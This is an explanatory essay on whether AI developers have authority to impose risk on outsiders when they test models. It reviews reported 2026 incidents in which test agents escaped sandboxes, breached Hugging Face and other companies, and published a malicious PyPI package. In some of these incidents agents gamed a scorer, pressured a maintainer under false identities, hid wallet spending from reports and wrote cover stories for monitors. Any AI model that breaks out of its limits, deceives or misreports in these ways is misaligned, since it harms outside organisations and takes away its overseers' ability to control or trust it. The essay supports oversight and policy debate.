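# Consent and authority to impose risk on outsiders through private AI research

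## How private AI tests reached outside organisations

Before releasing a model, AI companies test what it could do in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer networks. Tests of what a model can do are called *capability evaluations*. Companies often run them with the model's usual safeguards removed, because testers can't measure a skill if the model refuses to use it. In the spring and summer of 2026, models in tests at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing. They copied private data, took passwords and keys, and in one case published malicious software that ran on strangers' computers. Nobody had asked the owners for permission, and several learned of the intrusion only when the company wrote to them weeks or months later.

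Who may decide to expose other people to a risk is an old question in ethics and law, and the events raised it in a new form. It comes up whenever one party's project can hurt people who have no say in it, as with a nuclear plant upwind of a town or a prototype car on a public road.

A *third party*, or outsider, is a person or organisation exposed to an experiment's risk that neither runs the experiment nor has agreed to take part. *Risk imposition* is an act that gives someone else a chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. A laboratory therefore imposes any such risk when it starts the test. *Authority* is the standing to make a decision that others must accept, as distinct from the ability to carry it out. OpenAI had the ability to run its tests because it controlled the models and the computers, but it is disputed whether it also had the authority to expose outsiders to risk.

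*Containment* is the set of measures meant to keep a system under test from affecting anything outside the test. It was supposed to remove the question of consent and authority, since outsiders bear no risk if nothing gets out. The main cases of 2026 differ in how the tests came to reach outside. OpenAI's models broke through their containment in July. Anthropic's tests had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had connected theirs on purpose.

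### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The models ran as *agents*, which act on their own through software tools over many steps. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop dangerous cyber activity, to estimate the most that the models could do.

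Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. The one service between the sandboxes and the internet was a store of software packages, which OpenAI hosted so that agents could install the tools they needed. The store had a limited internet connection, and agents reached the internet through it.

OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that on 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although they were supposed to work alone. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the same service. In late June agents gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company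 took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, when the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the notes meant.

Agents were on the internet again the next day. On 9 July, one of them was searching for ExploitGym solutions when it found an application that ran a related hacking test and required no login. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running the application on Modal's machines. The agent took control of the customer's workspace, and agents then used it as a base for their later activity. Modal has confirmed that the isolation protecting the rest of its platform held.

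The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies store and publish AI models and datasets. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI reported, agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They also downloaded private datasets, including at least one from a user's account, and placed some of the material in public areas of the platform.

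Both companies provide *shared infrastructure*, meaning networks and services that many unrelated parties rely on, such as cloud hosts, package registries and code repositories. A break-in at one of them can affect its users as well as its owner. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said its models had used four accounts, each on a different outside service, during the attack. They had used one as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the account holders, and calls one of the services only "Organization 1" in its technical report.

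Hugging Face detected an attack by an autonomous AI agent system without knowing which model had powered it. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the system had got into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but was still working out whether partner or customer data had leaked. It had informed the police and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

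OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was at risk. On 19 July, OpenAI began a separate investigation after an internal alert. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of the two models involved as a "pre-release" model, but a week later it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype never intended for release. The other model was a version of GPT‑5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. A safety check before release protects a model's future users. The prototype was never going to have users outside OpenAI, so testing it could not serve that purpose, though the results could still inform the safeguards on later models.

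OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work on OpenAI's premises, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheated answers as real ones. Two of the investigators belong to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and that they worked out a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging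 Face*, reported that there were some 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

In its August account, OpenAI agrees that most agents already had the flag, and adds that its version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat. The intrusion therefore did not improve any scores. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they had reasoned that it was likely to hold the relevant files. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal. The investigators' evidence is limited because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. But about 1,300 of those transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which is much better evidence of motive than anything Hugging Face could have got from its own logs.

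The cost of the attack to Hugging Face is less clear. The company had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The computing was meant to benefit defenders generally, and the figure was not an estimate of the damage.

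### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations in six of those runs. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

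All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security evaluations for Anthropic. The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, again a hunt for a hidden string, this time on a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet connection, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

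The most serious harm occurred because Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's production data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

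In the second incident a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that programmers worldwide use to install Python software. The fictional company's instructions had mentioned a package that did not exist, and Claude created it as a trap. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to reach more of that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet was not real.

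An unreleased research model caused the third incident. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application using basic, well-known techniques. Later in the run, the model concluded that that target was real, and it stopped.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review, and wrote to the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The count of three covers only the organisations whose infrastructure Claude entered. It excludes the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package from the test.

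Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's, whose models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Claude had used a route that was already open, after being told in its instructions that none existed, so Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. The distinction matters for engineering, but it changes very little for the company whose database Claude reached, because in both cases a developer had started a test of offensive skill with the safeguards off, and the measures meant to protect outsiders did not work.

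Known intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers many kinds of test and is not the risk of each one, which was presumably much higher in the few environments that had a live connection and a difficult target. A single run can also reach many outsiders, as the scan of 9,000 targets shows. Nearly all of them seem to have borne what philosophers call a *pure risk*, a risk imposed on someone who ends up unharmed. Because it is disputed whether a pure risk wrongs anyone, the number of outsiders who may have been wronged here ranges from one, if only damage counts, to about 9,000.

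### A public body's test

Agents also reached outsiders from tests run by a public body, so private ownership of the laboratory was not the cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose job is to find out what the most advanced models can do and warn the government and the public, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks on which seven models, built by outside developers, attempted hacking exercises. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT‑5.6 Sol.

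In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and left public notes inviting other agents on the same exercise to reuse its accounts, which some of them did.

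No sandbox failed in this case, because AISI had itself switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also disabled the developers' filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner. AISI said that both choices were common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several instances harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on human vigilance.

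The maintainer who turned down the code was therefore put at risk but barely harmed, apart from the lost time and unease that the approach must have caused. AISI's public purpose made no difference to the maintainer's position, because AISI, like Anthropic, had not asked for agreement. A public tester may still have a better claim to authority than a private one, but that claim would have to rest on something other than the consent of the people put at risk. The case also shows that a high rate of misbehaviour can cause little damage. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8 per cent of AISI's runs and a tiny fraction of Anthropic's, but the damage in Anthropic's case was greater.

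### The Medicare portal and the wider count

Some of the exposure came from work other than hacking tests. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which holds aggregate figures for researchers. In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files after the site had repeatedly refused its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted his deputy, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that anyone's patient records were accessed.

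Some security researchers doubted that there had been a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs.

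Evidence from later in the year partly settles this. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, quotes the email in which OpenAI reported the matter. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The email also said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the vulnerability themselves. Both accounts can be true, because the agent needed no password, as the archived code suggests, but did much more than read a public page. If OpenAI's email is accurate, the agent ran commands on a government server without authorisation, whether or not that counts as a "hack".

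In September, Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, looked entirely normal. But Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. Martin reported that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had meanwhile linked several agents to attack techniques used against the same institute in May and June. Others had traced those agents to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of the activity in Transluce's analysis overlapped with cases already under review.

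OpenAI had logged the Medicare incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there opened the message the following afternoon.

The portal was one item in a long list. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) put the data still under review at roughly 50 petabytes. A notification is not proof of a break-in, and the known cases vary a great deal in weight:

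- Fortune (2026) reported that agents had turned a German wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI's reply, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed, was that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment of this kind.
- Agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months, an allegation that Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, relayed.
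- Four incidents from June came to light in October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one in which a search for public information ended with an agent inside an organisation's internal system, where it downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. In another, an agent got round a government website's block and took 24 years of data on hospital beds.
- Also in June, an agent paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, adds that the funds were test currency, so the owner probably lost little. The agent left the spending out of its report.
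- OpenAI's own customers were affected too. Agents placed 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded on outside hosting sites, and OpenAI could not warn the users because it had stripped out the information that would identify them, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*.

METR had collected 44 incidents from the major developers by late August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that these include agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Many such cases need not affect outsiders, so the collection covers more than tests that reached outside organisations.

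Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems before the tester did. Most of the other affected organisations depended on the tester to tell them, and until it did, they could not object or protect themselves.

| Who ran the test | Who bore the exposure | Prior relation to the tester | Known harm | When they learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI was a customer | Loss of credentials, internal data and four private code repositories | Found the intrusion itself by 16 July; heard from OpenAI on 20 July |
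| OpenAI, July | A customer of Modal | None reported | Agents controlled its workspace and used it as a relay | OpenAI was notifying service owners by 28 July |
| OpenAI, July | An account holder at "Organization 1" | None reported | Agents stored files in the account; no wider damage found | As above |
| Anthropic and Irregular | A company with the same name as a fictional target | None reported | Loss of credentials; access to several hundred database rows | Anthropic wrote to all three companies on 27 July and had reached two by 30 July |
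| Anthropic and Irregular | A security company, and the owners of 14 other systems | None reported; all installed software from PyPI | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; the security company lost credentials | The security company: as above |
| Anthropic and Irregular | A company found in a scan of about 9,000 targets | None reported | Break-in to one application | As above |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Maintainers of an open-source project, and other GitHub users | None reported | Deceptive messages and malicious code; no resulting harm found | Before the institute published its report |
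| OpenAI, June | Services Australia | None reported | Access to internal files and settings; no patient records found among them | Email of 10 September, read on 11 September |

### Four groups of exposed people

The people and organisations in these cases were connected to the tests in quite different ways, so an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Some of the outside organisations had contracts with the developer. Irregular is the clearest example. It supplied the environments and knew that they were for testing offensive skills, so it was a participant in those tests rather than a third party. Most contracts with a developer concern something else. A person who uploads a picture to ChatGPT has accepted OpenAI's terms, which may let the company train models on the picture, but OpenAI itself said that posting the images on outside sites was not an appropriate use of the data.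 Hugging Face also had a commercial relationship with OpenAI, as its supplier. A contract between two parties therefore may not cover a risk that one later imposes on the other.

Hugging Face, like Modal, GitHub and PyPI, also operated a shared service. Operators open their systems to the public and expect some abuse. They publish terms of use and have their own security teams. GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its terms. PyPI removed the malicious package automatically, and Hugging Face traced an intrusion of more than 17,000 recorded actions. Of everyone exposed, the operators were best able to notice and stop a test that had got out. They also had to handle the most traffic from agents.

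The users of those services dealt with the operator and generally had no contact with the developer. They include Modal's customer, the holder of the account at "Organization 1", the Hugging Face users whose credentials and private files the agents took, the companies that installed a package from PyPI during the affected hour, and the open-source maintainer. Some of these users had carelessly left a credential in public view or an application without a login. That explains how the agents got in, but whether it gave anyone permission is a separate question. Users also depended on others to inform them, because a tester that finds a misused account may know only which service hosts it.

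The strangers affected had no relationship with the developer or with any service that would have connected them to the test. They only had to be reachable over the internet. One company had the same name as an invented one, and another had an application with ordinary weaknesses that a scan found. Services Australia published health statistics that an agent had a question about, and the German wiki had pages that anyone could edit. Before a test begins, a developer can negotiate with its contractors and perhaps with the operators of the largest platforms. Anthropic could have raised the risk with Irregular in advance, but not with the owners of 9,000 targets, because a model would select those only once the test was running.

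## The view that developers may decide for themselves

One view is that a developer that can't ask outsiders for permission in advance doesn't need to, and may decide for itself which tests to run on its models and how much risk to other people is acceptable. *Self-authorisation* is a developer's approval of its own risky experiment under rules it wrote and can change. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such rules, describing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop work.

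### Why a developer might have the authority

The case for this view begins with the principle that people in a free society may do research unless a law forbids it, and that whoever wants to forbid it has to give reasons. By that principle, a company that writes safety rules for itself is doing more than it has to. This is convincing for work that stays on the company's own machines, but less so for a test that may end up on someone else's, because freedom of research doesn't include the use of other people's property. Defenders can answer that the company never meant to use it, and that almost everything people do puts others at some small risk; drivers, for example, don't ask pedestrians for permission. If they are right, the developer only has to keep the risk small, and the remaining dispute is about who should judge whether it is small enough.

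Developers have an obvious claim to judge the risks themselves, since they know far more about their models than anyone else does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was then developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. To reach it, an outside body would have needed the model, the tests and people able to interpret them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also ran an experiment, possible only with access to the model, to measure how much its ordinary protections would have helped. It found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

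The person who approves a test may not know what others in the company know. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it.

Defenders also argue that tests protect outsiders. If nobody measures what a model can do before its release, the public may learn of its dangerous abilities only when criminals use them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, requires such tests before the release of any model that could plausibly reach a dangerous level. Protecting outsiders is the best argument for self-authorisation because it gives them their own reason to want the tests.

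This argument justifies testing more than it justifies the way OpenAI tested in July. Even with refusals switched off, the company could have used its chain-of-thought monitors, because watching an agent doesn't stop it from trying its hardest. These monitors are automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that the monitors it had by August would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

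The last argument is that rivals will go ahead anyway, and that once a dangerous model is available, holding back a similar one protects few people. OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its framework. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

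That reasoning applies better to releases than to experiments. A criminal who can already use one company's model gains little from a second. But a rival's badly contained test doesn't make OpenAI's test any safer for Hugging Face. Each developer that runs such tests adds to the total risk of a break-in that outsiders face.

### How OpenAI approves its own work

The framework dates from April 2025. Before then, as Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The current procedure has five steps:

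1. OpenAI sets the thresholds. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. One way to reach Critical in hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.
2. OpenAI tests the model, mostly with automated tests that have pass marks set in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and may add deeper studies or outside experts' opinions.
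3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It also reads a Safeguards Report and recommends going ahead, more evaluation or stronger protection.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

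The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The group also recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides on them. The only check on the chief executive is the board, which is also part of the company.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that for hacking, the Critical threshold is extremely high and the High threshold is vague. It also finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would consider enough.

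Stopping a single run is more routine. Since August, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that monitors flag as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out further controls. 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reported that training now takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that research runs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Restarting got less attention, although on 26 August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

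The framework offers little to outsiders like those affected in July. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far less severe. OpenAI notes that its other protections deal with lesser harms, but the framework contains no threshold for them. The framework also applies mainly to deployments, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. If OpenAI expects a severe risk from a model still in development, it chooses when to apply the rules, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases. Much of the procedure may therefore never have applied to the unreleased prototype behind the July attack.

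### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, relies instead on documents that Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

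The argument from rivals is decisive here, because whether Anthropic stops now depends on its competitors' position as well as on the danger. One can defend the change as honest, since a company that expects to break a promise under competitive pressure does better to withdraw it openly. But a programmer who installs a malicious package from PyPI is no safer when Anthropic is behind its rivals than when it is ahead. The change also shows that a self-imposed rule gives outsiders little protection, because Anthropic was able to withdraw its own promise.

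Anthropic still stops work when it chooses to. It halted its cyber evaluations on the first day of its July review, months after dropping the pledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to delays, made to allow for more security, in the first stage of training a recent model.

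### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI's decisions in August show how a developer stops and restarts its own work. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. The finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities came on 7 August.

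On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Some work on Astra also continued because it met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

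OpenAI accepted burdens that a company concerned only with speed would not have accepted. It reported that the restraint delayed its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

The large run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted it two days later. Before restarting, OpenAI had wanted to study the models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", but it did not say in its August statements how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI set the conditions, gathered the evidence and decided that the evidence met them. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

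OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't define what that standard must include. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by specifying safeguards that it considers sufficient. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work, and *Path to Astra* linked readers to the announcement of the 2025 version.

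The board's committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the July incident, and outside advisers helped to establish what had happened. But in its two August statements on the pause, OpenAI did not mention needing the agreement of anyone outside the company, including Hugging Face, before resuming. The new controls did not settle the problem. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

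### Judging one's own cause

The main objection is that nobody should be judge in their own cause, a legal maxim known in Latin as *nemo iudex in causa sua*. It applies to AI tests both because the developer is biased and because it lacks standing to decide for outsiders.

Developers are biased because they bear the whole loss from delaying a test, while much of the loss from an escape falls on other people. Even an honest manager in that position will be tempted to call a risk acceptable too soon. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". As Gioino noted, Chan had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, among his co-authors, so he was hardly hostile to the companies.

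Defenders can reply that escapes hurt developers too, so developers have good reason to invest in containment. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI had to quarantine the prototype and delay training runs. But a developer's interests overlap only partly with those of outsiders, and least with those of small outsiders. The victims that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing, so without its own review, Anthropic might have suffered no consequences from their losses.

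Even an unbiased developer would have a problem of standing, meaning the right to decide for the people put at risk. If a man correctly judges that his bonfire is unlikely to burn his neighbour's fence, he has still made a decision about her fence. Better information might cure his bias, but it wouldn't give him the right to decide for her. He would have that right only if someone else could say no. Developers and their supporters have proposed several outside checks on self-authorisation, but these seem better at correcting bias than at giving someone else the power to refuse.

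### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Such *embedded evaluators* would improve on existing practice. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and they are available. The METR and Redwood researchers arrived only after the July attack. An embedded evaluator might have seen the agents' notes in May and asked what they meant. Access helps less when there is too much material for people to read, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators had used on the agents' records "super, super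 unreliable".

The companies pledged to give evaluators access. An evaluator who objects to a run can tell management, and perhaps the public, and the company may well back down to avoid embarrassment. But the evaluator could block the run only if the company needed the evaluator's signature to start, and OpenAI's framework contains no such requirement. A company that adopted one voluntarily could later drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

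### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's Safeguards Report is already close to one. In it, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. For a model that might misbehave on its own, they could argue that it isn't capable of acting alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it in time, or that it has no channel for doing harm. OpenAI suggests checking that last claim with "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past deliberately weakened versions of the controls.

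Developers mostly produce these reports before deployment. Writing one before a training run or a hacking test would force the developer to explain, while there is still time to change the plan, why nothing will get out. OpenAI took a step towards this in August, when it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

How much a safety case achieves depends heavily on who reads it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated, so a safety case written in June could have cited evidence that the sandbox was sound. A sceptical reader might have asked why the package store needed any connection to the internet. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would read the case first and the chief executive last. A safety case lets outsiders refuse a risk only if someone outside the company has to accept the case before work begins.

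### Common limits for the industry

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece, or token. Its log-perplexity is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

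log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Lower scores mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the essay's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for recent models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, and the company expects another jump in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

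Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admits. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers greatly increases its abilities without changing its perplexity. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A commenter from METR, cited in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubts that perplexity is exactly the right basis for limits but prefers it to computing power alone, because developers keep getting more out of the same computing power.

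A common limit would answer the argument from rivals, since no signatory could claim that the others were about to go ahead. It would also let each developer object when another broke the agreement. This would place a power to refuse outside each company, but with its competitors rather than with the people exposed to its tests. So far the limit is only a proposal. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed.

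The proposal also concerns how capable a model may become, whereas the outsiders harmed in July were harmed by how OpenAI tested the models it had. A first limit at 0.70 would presumably not have affected those tests, because in November OpenAI still described that level as not yet reached.

### Dissent among employees

If developers may decide because they know their systems best, the views of the people with that knowledge matter. Some have publicly disagreed with their employers' pace. After the Hugging Face attack, several leading safety experts signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Forlini describes as a call for countries to coordinate the pace of development. According to Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki argued in a September essay, days after the launch of Astra, that laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to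 keep scaling at full speed. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote the same month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Mills reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. The sources said these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

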